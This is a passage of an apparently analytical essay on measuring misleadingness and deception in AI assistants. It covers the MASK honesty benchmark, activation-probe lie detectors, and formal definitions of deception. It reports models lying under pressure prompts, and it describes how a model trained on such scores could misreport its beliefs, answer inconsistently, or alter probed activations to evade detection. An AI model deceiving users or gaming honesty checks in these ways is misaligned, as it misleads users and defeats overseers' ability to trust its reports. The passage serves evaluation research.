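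If the penalty for deception is infinite, the sender can do better with a looser convention, sending the favorable message whenever the claim is true and half the time when it is false. A receiver who hears the message raises their belief in the claim to one half and acts. When the claim is false, a sender following this convention incurs no penalty, because the message was the expected one. Yet the sender has knowingly made the receiver more inclined to believe a false claim. With the sender's belief as the target and the prior as the comparison belief, the message scores +0.42 bits.

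Eilat and Neeman's distance therefore compares a message's effect with the effect the expected message would have had. It matches the distance from the sender's belief only when the expected message would have fully conveyed that belief. The deception penalty in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model instead uses the gap between the receiver's expectation and the sender's.

### Asking an AI system what it believes

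Measuring against the sender's beliefs requires finding out what they are. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so testers rely on a working definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

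Each of their 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance while drafting a press statement. The researchers then ask the model the question neutrally three times, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model converts every reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. An example counts as a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts the belief shown in its neutral answers. It does not count as a lie if the model evades the question or its neutral answers conflict. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, and a separate accuracy score compares the model's belief with the truth.

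The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 86.4%. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, with the pressure removed, whether it stood by what it had said. Its answers matched their verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This match gives the verdicts some support, although the answers come from the model whose honesty is in doubt.

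MASK tests for lying and does not include a receiver. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out deception by omission. Someone building a misleadingness score can borrow MASK's method of eliciting beliefs, but still has to measure the message's effect on the user.

Even MASK does not elicit beliefs in every example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of example, one of which has no belief questions because the system prompt supplies the relevant facts privately. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, puts this type at 27% of the examples. Here the testers set the belief themselves, much as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their house seller. Setting the belief is more reliable than eliciting it, but it works only for facts that testers can plant.

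### What the MASK scores show

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A measure based on the truth would therefore tend to favor models trained with more compute, while one based on the sender's beliefs would tend to favor those trained with less.

Part of the honesty result may come from the scoring rule. A model that answers inconsistently has "no belief" and so cannot lie, and the researchers found that smaller models are less consistent. Suppose a weak model lies on 30 of 100 examples, is honest on 20, evades 10 and has no consistent belief on 40. Its honesty score is 70%. Leaving out the 40 examples without a belief lowers the score to 50%, and also leaving out the evasions lowers it to 40%. In the comments on a LessWrong post about *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader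 argued for counting only honest answers and lies. The benchmark's creators replied that an appendix to their paper drops the "no belief" cases but keeps the evasions. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, another forum post about MASK, was published alongside a warning that an improvement due to more evasion or inconsistency would be bad news.

More recent papers use MASK to test other models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's coding model with several others, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests whether adjusting a model's internal activations makes it more honest.

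| Model | Honesty score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | Ren and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| Code World Model | about 45% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.6% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* |
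| Llama-3.3-70B, with steering | 75.5% to 81.2% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* |

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would score. The rows are only roughly comparable, partly because Ren and colleagues used all 1,500 examples, including 500 they keep private. Scores also depend on the settings. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version of the test, lets a user repeat each pressure prompt and count the example as a lie if any attempt produces one. A model that lies on 20% of attempts would be counted as lying 20% of the time with one attempt and 67% with five.

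*Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the benchmark on 12 models that can process images and found high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The models also played a social game in which an imposter must deceive the others. Honesty scores did not significantly predict success as the imposter, but 12 models are too few to rule out a connection, and playing a game that calls for deception is very different from answering a question.

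The judging step can probably be improved. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that reads five neutral answers along with the statement made under pressure and gives one overall score. On MASK's factual examples, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed lies and false alarms, was 0.978, compared with 0.780 for the paper's re-implementation of MASK's step-by-step judging. The step-by-step method did worse because errors and abstentions compounded across steps. But the test used only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and measured agreement with a reference judge's labels, which could be wrong about what the model believed. On another type of example, many of the detector's false alarms occurred when the model continued a draft that already contained a false claim. The reference judge did not treat continuing the draft as committing to the claim.

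### Stated probabilities

MASK records a belief as an answer, but the misleadingness score needs a probability. The difference matters most for overclaiming. Suppose an assistant gives a claim a probability of 0.55, tells the user it is almost certain, and raises the user's probability from 0.50 to 0.95. MASK would classify the assistant as honest, because its statement and its belief are both "yes". The misleadingness score is −0.93 bits if the belief is rounded up to 1, but +0.99 bits if the actual 0.55 is the target.

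Testers can ask for the probability directly, but they need to word the question carefully. *Confidently Deceptive* asks separately how defensible an answer is and how likely it is to be true, and only the second reply belongs in the target.

Counting repeated answers is a poor way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. A model that gives the claim a probability of 0.80 may answer "yes" every time because "yes" is its best guess. Ten identical answers show that the guess is stable, but the model may still be uncertain.

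### Reading beliefs from activations

Because a model may misreport its beliefs, some researchers try to read them from its internal activations with a probe, usually a simple classifier trained on true and false statements. Such a probe is useful only if it responds to what the model believes, rather than to another feature that correlated with truth in the training examples.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined a model's "default belief" as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checked for consistency by sampling five replies. They measured how well eight existing probes ranked answers that agreed with the default belief above those that contradicted it. A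 score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. But a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed both answers after this instruction, a probe based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

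In another test, the false answer followed the instructions and the true answer broke them. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer appeared as "[11]" and the right one as "(13)". On examples like this, seven of the eight earlier methods ranked the false answer higher more often than not. The eighth tended to rank false answers above true ones on two of the other four tests, so it was no more reliable. A probe that favors obedient answers over true ones would be a poor guide to the beliefs of an assistant that misleads users because its operator told it to.

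The researchers' own probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions required the wrong answer, scored about 0.98 with the characters and perfectly on the three tests for misleading cues. However, they designed its training data with those cues in mind, and they expect that other misleading cues remain. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

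The researchers also discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so belief and truth coincided throughout the test. A probe could therefore pass and still be a poor target for sincere mistakes, which are the cases where the choice between truth and belief matters. The probe's output would also need calibrating before it could serve as a probability.

### Labeling human texts by belief

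Testers wouldn't need to elicit beliefs if a text revealed whether its author believed it. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested whether texts reveal this in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* They asked participants to write persuasive arguments, for example that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and labeled an argument deceptive if it contradicted the writer's reported belief. A true claim could therefore count as deceptive and a false one as sincere.

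In the researchers' first German collection, of 1,031 texts, participants reported their beliefs after writing. The researchers worried that arguing for a position might have made people more inclined to believe it. So for a second German collection and an English one, totaling 1,772 texts, participants first chose and confirmed a statement they strongly believed. They then each wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim.

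None of the linguistic cues the researchers examined, including pronouns, emotional words and sentence length, was significantly related to the deception labels in any of the three collections. Classifiers performed close to chance. On another collection of texts, which gave opinions on topics such as abortion, a fine-tuned language model scored close to 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. The researchers suspect that success on such collections depends on quirks of how the texts were gathered.

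The study suggests that testers should not infer a sender's belief from the message alone. It doesn't show that all deception is undetectable in text, because these writers had little at stake and were arguing a side on request. It also makes sense to ask AI systems for their beliefs before the persuasive task, which is easier than with people because testers can ask in a separate conversation that the argument cannot influence.

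### Errors in the elicited belief

Any error in the sender's reported belief carries over into the score. For the user whose belief in an interaction fell from 0.40 to 0.20, the score is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−0.415), or 0.72 bits, if the assistant's elicited belief is 0.80. If a differently worded question yields 0.55, the score is 0.36 bits. The assistant then looks half as misleading, even though the message and its effect on the user are unchanged.

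The error in the score equals the error in the sender's elicited belief multiplied by the change in the receiver's log odds. That change is 1.42 bits in the drug example and 4.25 bits for a receiver who moves from 0.50 to 0.95, so the same elicitation error makes the score error about three times as large in the second case (see table).

| Sender's elicited belief | Score when the receiver moves from 0.40 to 0.20 | Score when the receiver moves from 0.50 to 0.95 |
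|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.36 | +0.99 |
| 0.70 | +0.58 | +0.35 |
| 0.80 | +0.72 | −0.08 |

In the drug example, the reply counts as misleading for any elicited belief above about 0.29, so a tester can be fairly sure that it misleads even if it's uncertain by how much. For the move to 0.95, an error of 0.10 in the elicited belief is enough to change the classification from misleading to informative. Messages with large effects, which are usually the ones testers care about most, need the most accurate elicitation.

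Because the score changes in proportion to the elicited belief, random errors in eliciting it tend to cancel over many questions, as long as they are unrelated to how far each receiver's belief moved. But a systematic error, such as a model consistently reporting probabilities 0.10 too high, remains even when the score is averaged over a thousand conversations.

### Sincere mistakes

This target excuses any mistake the sender sincerely believes, which is both its strength and its main weakness. The reply based on the outdated drug database scored +2 bits against the truth, but if the assistant believed the 0.10 it conveyed, the reply scores −0.33 against that belief and looks helpful. An assistant that carelessly settled on 0.10 without consulting a database gets the same score.

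Measuring against the sender's beliefs also lets developers look honest by keeping a system ignorant. A company could leave reports of side effects out of what its assistant reads. The assistant would then score well when it reassured customers, because its reassurances would match what it believes.

One reply is that a measure of dishonesty need not also detect ignorance. Ren and colleagues report accuracy alongside honesty for this reason, and a developer who publishes both cannot easily hide a badly informed system. But the two scores don't distinguish a careless assistant from an unlucky one, since both are honest and inaccurate. Telling them apart requires a benchmark based on what the evidence supported.

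### Conflicting beliefs

Elicitation sometimes yields more than one belief. Suppose three phrasings of the interaction question yield beliefs of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.25. The scores are then 0.72, 0.36 and −0.06 bits, so the assistant counts as misleading the user under the first two phrasings and slightly informing them under the third. Averaging the beliefs gives a score of 0.34 bits, but that assumes the differences are noise around one underlying belief.

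MASK keeps such cases in the total but never counts them as lies, which favors inconsistent models unless testers also report how many cases there were. Role-play makes the problem worse, since a model gives different answers when playing a conspiracy theorist than when acting as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's answer as the benchmark. They justify this on safety grounds, because users see the same false claims whatever the model's internal reason for making them. That is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't establish which answer the model "really" believes.

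The benchmark should also reflect what the sender believes when it sends the message, which may depend on a document it read earlier in the conversation. If testers ask about that belief in a fresh conversation, the model won't have the document, but if they ask in the original one, it will still be under pressure to mislead. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding prompts that offer new evidence. For conversations from ordinary use, testers could give the model the same documents in a fresh conversation without the incentive to mislead.

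A tester can best answer this objection by fixing the elicitation method before seeing the scores and reporting the range of scores across phrasings. If the sign is the same for every phrasing, the conflict matters little. If the sign changes, the tester should say that the measure doesn't show whether the sender misled anyone.

### Training on reported beliefs

The objection is more serious when developers train a system on the score. The system can lower its score by changing either what it tells users or what it reports believing. Suppose the assistant in the drug example really gives an interaction a probability of 0.80 but learns to report 0.20, the belief it produced in the user. Its score falls from +0.72 to −0.13 bits, although it tells the user the same thing. If it always did this, its score could never be positive, because the target would be the receiver's own posterior. Under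 MASK's rule, it could also avoid a penalty by answering the neutral questions inconsistently. This is a prediction about incentives, since the MASK studies described above did not train models on the benchmark's score.

Developers could elicit the belief from a copy of the model saved before training, since training cannot alter that copy. This suits stable facts, but the copy lacks anything the model has learned since. Developers could also mix in questions with known answers and use a proper scoring rule to reward accurate probabilities. Misreporting would then lower the model's expected reward, provided it couldn't tell which questions they would check.

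Replacing reported beliefs with a probe would not remove the incentive, because the system might learn to change the activations that the probe reads. Cundy and Gleave found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion. Using the measure only for evaluation is safer, but a developer who repeatedly picks the best-scoring version of a model still selects for whatever improves the score, including misreported beliefs.

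## Measuring against what the evidence supports

If a score doesn't depend on what the sender believes, the sender gains nothing by misreporting that belief, and a sincere but careless mistake no longer earns a good score. One benchmark that is independent of the sender's beliefs is the full-information posterior, the belief that a stated body of evidence supports when read correctly. Scoring against this posterior instead of the truth avoids penalizing the sender for what nobody could have known.

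The definition is incomplete until the tester specifies whose evidence counts, which probabilities to start from, and who decides what a correct reading is.

The belief that the evidence supports also depends on the starting probability. Suppose a report favors a drug interaction 4 to 1, meaning that its findings would be four times as probable if the drugs interact than if they don't. Someone who starts at 0.50 should then move to 0.80, but someone who starts at 0.10, because most pairs of drugs don't interact, should move only to 0.31. A reply that raises a user from 0.40 to 0.60 brings them closer to the first target (−0.35 bits) but further from the second (+0.22 bits), so the report alone doesn't determine whether the reply misled them.

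### Whose evidence

Suppose an assistant and a user both start from even odds that two drugs interact. The assistant has evidence that favors an interaction 4 to 1, so it assigns a probability of 0.80. The user has private evidence against an interaction, perhaps from having taken the drugs together for years without trouble. That evidence counts 6 to 1 against, so the user assigns a probability of 0.14. The assistant then tells the user everything it knows. The user combines the two ratios into odds of 4 to 6 and ends at 0.40, which is the right belief for someone who has both pieces of evidence.

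After this full disclosure, the user's belief is still 0.48 bits from the 0.80 that the assistant's evidence supports, but it matches what the pooled evidence supports. Subtracting the distance at the user's prior gives −1.09 bits for the first target and −0.29 bits for the second. Both scores are negative, so the disclosure would count as informative under either target.

The two targets conflict when the assistant exaggerates. To bring this user to 0.80, it would have to present its evidence as 24 to 1. That exaggeration scores −1.57 bits against the assistant's own evidence, the best possible score, but +0.27 against the pooled evidence. A developer who trained on the first target would teach the assistant to overstate its case to anyone with good reason to doubt it.

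Pooling also corrects the score of the assistant that listed a drug's ingredients for a pharmacist. The honest list scored +1.97 bits against the assistant's belief of 0.20. If the pharmacist correctly concluded 0.90 from the list and their own knowledge, the list scores −1.65 bits against that belief.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. If the assistant and the user had both read the same trial, the calculation would count it twice. Testers also have to find out what evidence the user had, and asking for a prior isn't enough. If a user's belief is 0.14 because of a baseless rumor, the correct pooled belief is still 0.80. A tester who assumed that every prior was based on good evidence would set the target at 0.40 and reward an assistant for deferring to the rumor.

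### When the sender always reads correctly

Economic models often settle all three questions by assumption. In the model by Bertomeu and Cheynel, the receiver wants to estimate a quantity θ, such as a job applicant's ability, and the sender wants the estimate to be high. Both know that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The sender sees a signal *s*, which is θ plus a random error, and the correct belief is the expectation of θ given that signal:

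$$\mathbb{E}(\theta \mid s) = \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

Here the two variances are those of ability and of the error. If they are equal, λ is 0.5 and a signal of 2 supports an estimate of 1. The deception penalty is

$$\frac{e}{2}\big(P(r) - \mathbb{E}(\theta \mid s)\big)^2$$

where *P*(*r*) is the receiver's estimate after the report *r*, and *e* sets the size of the penalty.

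This formula does not include the applicant's real ability. If the signal is wrong by chance and the ability is −1, a sender who brings the receiver's estimate to 1 receives no penalty. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that the expected penalty is proportional to the receiver's remaining uncertainty minus the uncertainty that the signal leaves, so the sender is never penalized for errors in its evidence.

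The model also penalizes lying, and *c* is the size of that penalty. The table applies their formulas to a case where ability, signal error and language noise each have a variance of 1 and the language noise averages zero. The receiver's uncertainty starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.50, because that much uncertainty remains even when the signal is known.

| Lying penalty *c* | Deception penalty *e* | Language noise passed on | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty |
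|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 35% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 35% | 4.32 | 0.52 |

The last two rows show that cutting both penalties to a tenth of their size leaves the receiver equally well informed but makes the exaggeration ten times as large. As the lying penalty approaches zero with the deception penalty fixed, the receiver learns everything in the signal while the exaggeration grows without limit. When the lying penalty is exactly zero, the equilibrium they study conveys nothing, because nothing ties the words to their meaning.

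Bertomeu and Cheynel then find that, with these two penalties, a very high deception penalty and a moderate lying penalty (0.5 in the example) bring nearly full disclosure with the least loss to the sender. That loss can fall close to zero with an added term that raises the penalty for reports that are both untruthful and deceptive and lowers it for untruths that mislead nobody.

The sender in the original model always gives the signal its correct weight, so it believes what its evidence supports. An AI system may overrate its sources. Suppose an assistant sees a signal of 2, gives it a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5, and brings the receiver to its own estimate of 1.6. The squared gap between the receiver's belief and the assistant's is zero, but the squared gap between the receiver's belief and the correct belief of 1 is 0.36. Anyone who applies this penalty to an AI system has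 to choose which of these gaps to measure, a choice the original model never requires.

### How a particular sender uses a message

Evidence can include knowledge of the sender. Gregory McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) defines deception by comparing a sender with the population of senders it belongs to. As Fallis and Lewis explain the definition, the receiver knows only how the average sender uses a message. A sender misuses the message if someone who knew that sender's own habits would give the true answer a higher probability, and at least one false answer a lower probability, than the receiver does. Misuse is deception if the sender also benefits. McWhirter's *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* applies the definition to begging by chicks and bluffing by mantis shrimps.

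Suppose typical assistants write "no known interaction" for 20% of interacting drug pairs and 80% of safe pairs. A user who starts with a 0.40 probability that a pair interacts should fall to 0.14 after reading this message. But one assistant writes it for 90% of all pairs, whether or not they interact. Someone who knew this would learn nothing from the message and stay at 0.40. The message scores +0.29 bits when the target is that informed reader's belief and the comparison belief is the prior.

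The score is the same whether or not these drugs interact. But McWhirter's conditions refer to the true answer, so the message is misuse only if the drugs do interact. His definition combines an evidence-based standard with a truth-based one.

Fallis and Lewis object that a sender can misuse a message without misleading anyone. In their example, three states are equally likely, and one message from a typical sender moves the receiver to probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A rogue sender always uses this message in the first two states and never in the third, so an informed reader would move to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the first state is true, the rogue sender has misused the message, but the receiver has still moved closer to the truth. The misleadingness score avoids this problem because it takes the receiver's final distance from the informed reader's belief and subtracts the distance at the prior.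 These distances are 0.32 and 0.58 bits, so the message scores −0.26.

They also object that senders can mislead without misuse, because if every sender follows the same misleading strategy, none departs from the average. In one of their cases, such a strategy lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/3 to 2/9. Subtracting the prior does not help. The receiver knows how senders behave and has drawn the correct conclusion, so its belief is itself the target. The message scores −0.82 bits against the evidence and +0.58 bits against the truth.

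The disagreement is about whether a person who reasons correctly from everything they know can still be misled. Fallis and Lewis think so, but a measure based on that person's evidence cannot detect it. As a precaution, anyone testing an AI system should find out what users take a phrase to mean instead of assuming that they have already learned the system's habits.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

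Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". She is in these conditions if she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

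The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because Tarsney leaves out much of what philosophers usually grant an ideal thinker. The addressee doesn't see information that isn't publicly available. Tarsney also doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions from the records, reasons well in general, or has unlimited time. He wants conditions that researchers could actually, or nearly, put people in before asking them what they believe. Her considered judgment is about what it would be appropriate to believe in her actual situation, which will usually match what she would believe after seeing everything.

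Tarsney considers using the belief that the evidence justifies as the benchmark, but rejects this as paternalistic. A system aiming for that belief might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects because people would overreact to it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.99 that the vaccine is safe. A user's probability would fall to 0.80 if they heard about the side effects and stay at 0.97 if they didn't. Concealment then scores 0.25 bits better than disclosure. Tarsney adds that telling benign paternalism from harmful deception would require controversial judgments about rationality, and that developers or regulators would end up promoting their own beliefs.

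His alternative only partly solves this problem. If the user would settle on 0.97 after studying the whole record, concealing the side effects leaves her with that same belief, so the concealment still isn't deceptive by his definition. Any measure based only on a person's final belief can reward hiding facts that the person would misinterpret. Also asking the user how common side effects are would at least reveal what she had not learned.

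If the benchmark is what the user would conclude from the evidence, it also includes her mistakes in interpreting it. Suppose the public record supports a probability of 0.80 for an interaction, but a user who studied it for a week would misread it and settle on 0.10. An assistant that raises her probability from 0.40 to 0.80 scores −0.48 bits against the correct reading and +1.33 against her own. Tarsney's definition therefore counts the assistant as deceiving her, even though it told her what the record shows.

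The choice of benchmark should depend on the question. A user's likely misreading is a poor reason to fault a correct answer when specialists broadly agree on how to read the evidence, as they often do about drug interactions. On a divisive political question, Tarsney's worry about who decides is much stronger, and a standard based on users' own considered views is easier to defend.

Another objection is that Tarsney's definition covers too much. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that behavioral definitions do not consistently distinguish deception from mere error. His alternative brings back belief-like and desire-like states, defined so minimally that even a thermostat has them. The objection matters if a tester wants to accuse a system of scheming, but it matters less for a measure of misleadingness, which is meant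 to include errors.

### Careless error and misleading evidence

Suppose three assistants each lower a user's probability that two drugs interact from 0.40 to 0.10, and each believes the 0.10 it conveys. The drugs do interact. The first assistant had a good report that supported 0.80 but misread it. The second correctly read an outdated database that supported 0.10, and in its case no better source existed. The third read the same outdated database, but in its case one search would have found a current one that supported 0.90.

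| Target | Misread a good report | Outdated database, nothing better | Outdated database, better one available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +2.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Sender's posterior | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Evidence the assistant had | +1.48 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Evidence it could have obtained | +1.48 | −0.33 | +1.74 |

Only the evidence-based targets separate these cases. Under both, the assistant that misread its report is at fault and the one whose evidence was itself misleading is not. The assistant that didn't look further is at fault only if the target includes evidence it could have obtained. Leaving that evidence out would again reward a developer for keeping the system ignorant, so a measure meant to hold developers responsible should include it.

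"Could have obtained" needs a limit, since a sufficiently expensive trial might settle almost any question. Tarsney discusses a related proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. He considers this insufficient because true statements can mislead too, but a tester can still tie the standard to what current systems can do. For example, the tester could count every source that the assistant's tools could reach in the time it normally takes to reply. The tester has to set this limit before scoring, or they will be tempted to include whichever document would have prevented the error.

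This benchmark is fair to the sender because it doesn't penalize them for relying on misleading evidence, but a good score may falsely reassure users. If a field's published studies tend to support false conclusions, an assistant that summarizes them faithfully will score well on every question while making its users' beliefs less accurate.

### Approximating the target

Tarsney says the most direct way to measure his version would be to record people's beliefs before and after they read an AI system's output, then give them the available information and time to think, and record the beliefs they endorse. He considers this unrealistic at scale, because testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work and developers can easily produce many variants of it. He proposes doing this once per generation of AI systems and using the results to train other systems that detect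 misleading statements and add context.

Expert panels are a substitute that requires less work. The experts should see the same documents as the assistant and give their probabilities separately before discussing them. They can still share a mistaken view common in their field, or use knowledge that isn't in the documents, in which case the target no longer represents only the assistant's evidence. Averaging their probabilities is reasonable when they have all read the same material, but not when each has separate evidence. If three experts start from even odds and each has independent evidence favoring a claim 4 to 1, each will say 0.80 and the average will be 0.80, although their combined evidence supports 0.98.

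A panel's verdict can be useful even if its members disagree about the target. The leaflet reply in the original drug example counts as misleading against any target above about 0.29, so experts whose targets ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 would all conclude that it misled the user.

Giving the documents to a stronger model is faster still, but the two models may have learned the same mistakes. If the stronger model also misreads the good report as supporting 0.10, the careless assistant's score falls from +1.48 to −0.33 and no longer shows its error. A model trained after the answer became known may also have learned the answer in training, which moves the target toward the truth without the tester noticing. This method also can't be used to test the most capable system available, because there is no stronger model.

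Tasks with computable answers avoid disputes about what the evidence supports. Suppose testers flip a coin to choose between two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and show the assistant one red ball drawn from the chosen urn. The ball favors the first urn by 4 to 1, so the target probability for that urn is 0.80. But an assistant that handles urns perfectly may still misjudge a medical study, where nobody states how reliable the findings are. Testers can make the task more realistic by writing documents with stated error rates, although the assistant may then draw on background knowledge that the testers' calculation omits.

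These tasks are most useful for checking the other methods. A panel or model that answers the urn questions incorrectly should not be used to set targets for drug questions. Testers can also use questions whose answers later become known, since scoring against well-calibrated readings of the evidence should give about the same average as scoring against the truth. A large gap between the two averages over many independent questions suggests that the documents were misread or were misleading, and testers would have to recheck them to find out which.

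## Comparing with what the receiver believed before

Besides a target, the tester needs a comparison belief, and the simplest one is the receiver's prior. By this comparison, a message misleads if it moves the receiver further from the target. The tester can ask the receiver for the prior directly and doesn't have to work out what else the sender might have said.

### Skyrms's definition

In a 2010 book on signaling, the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition of deception that uses the prior. He wanted the definition to cover animals and even bacteria, so it refers to probabilities and payoffs but not to intentions. As Fallis and Lewis explain, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and gain at the receiver's expense.

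A game from Skyrms's book, retold as a story about an imaginary species, illustrates the definition. The species has three equally common types of female, and a male who meets one has to choose where to mate without knowing her type. Each cell in the table gives the female's payoff and then the male's.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
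| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one. A male initially assigns a probability of 1/3 to each type. After receiving the shared signal, he assigns 1/2 to terrestrial, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic, and he chooses the beach. If the female is terrestrial, she has misled him by Skyrms's definition, because the signal raised his probability for a false type, amphibious, from 1/3 to 1/2.

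Skyrms measures this change from the male's prior, but he judges benefit by comparing the outcome with the one that would have followed if the male had known her type for certain. The male would then have taken her to dry land, where she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. On the beach she gets 10 and he gets 8, so she has gained at his expense, and the signal counts as deceptive.

Measuring benefit against the prior as well would reverse that verdict. Without a signal, the male would choose the water, which has the best average payoff for him (6.7), and he and the terrestrial female would both get nothing. Her signal therefore raises his payoff from 0 to 8. A tester who wants to know whether a sender profits at the user's expense should measure payoffs and beliefs against the same baseline. Otherwise, a message that makes both parties better off can count as exploitation.

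### The shell game

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they object to his test for "misleading". In their example, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift one. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities move from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, so seeing the empty third cup counts as misleading by Skyrms's definition. But you have only ruled out a false possibility. The probability of the right cup rose in the same proportion, and the misleadingness score against the truth is −0.58 bits.

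Skyrms's definition also gives strange results when evidence comes in stages. Suppose the first of three states is true. One piece of evidence moves your probabilities from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and a second moves them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each step counts as misleading because it raises the probability of a false state, but the combined change does not, because it raises the probability of the true state and lowers both others. The misleadingness scores of the two steps are −0.26 and −0.32 bits, which add up to −0.58, the score for the combined change.

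Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. The logarithmic and Brier scores agree about their cases, so they don't choose one. The scores can disagree when a question has more than two answers. Suppose a patient gives three diagnoses a probability of 1/3 each, and a message shifts all the probability from one wrong diagnosis to the other. The logarithmic score doesn't change, because the right diagnosis is still at 1/3, but the Brier score, which is the total squared error, rises from 0.67 to 0.89. If it matters which wrong answer people end up with, the tester should use the Brier score or ask about each diagnosis separately.

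In a second version of the mating game, one signal does mislead by this standard. Females are either terrestrial or amphibious, in equal numbers. Terrestrial females send the signal three quarters of the time and amphibious females send it three eighths of the time, so a male who receives it gives "terrestrial" a probability of 2/3. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability he assigns to her true type falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which scores +0.58 bits.

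Skyrms would also call this deception, because the amphibious female gets a payoff of 4 from the signal and would get 0 if the male knew her type. But she could get 12 by sending another signal, which leaves his belief at 1/2. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading signal could be a mistake. Under Skyrms's usual assumptions about evolution, it would become rarer, because its payoff is below the amphibious females' average of 4.5. An AI system can also mislead people without benefiting anyone, and a measure of effects on belief should count those cases whether or not anyone calls them deception.

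### Firefly mimicry

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms regards this as deception, as most people probably would. Whether it counts as deception by Fallis and Lewis's standard depends on what the males have come to expect.

Suppose a *Photinus* male starts with a probability of 1/3 each for a mate, a predator and nobody nearby. When the mimicry is new, almost every flash he sees comes from a mate, so a flash changes his probabilities to 0.90, 0.10 and 0. A predator's flash then scores +1.74 bits. Once the mimicry is established and males have adjusted their responses, he can infer from a flash only that somebody is there. His probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as in the shell game, and a predator's flash scores −0.58 bits.

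Fallis and Lewis at first accepted the consequence that established mimicry is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive. They considered calling a signal misleading even when it makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate, but then the empty cup would be misleading too. They also considered calling it deception merely to prevent someone from becoming better informed, but most philosophers describe that as keeping a person in the dark.

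Fallis and Lewis (2021) later changed their minds, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they hold that the signal misleads the male. They still grant that he learns something true, namely that he has met either the real thing or a mimic. They explain why the signal is misleading with a new account of a signal's propositional content, which is roughly what the signal means.

This revision does not affect the misleadingness score, because the score depends only on the male's probabilities. Users who know that some of an assistant's recommendations are paid advertisements are in a similar position. A paid recommendation that looks just like an honest one may still leave them better informed than they were before, in which case it counts as informative when measured from the prior. Anyone who objects to the disguise itself needs a separate rule about what a recommendation means,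 or a different comparison belief.

### Deceptive regret
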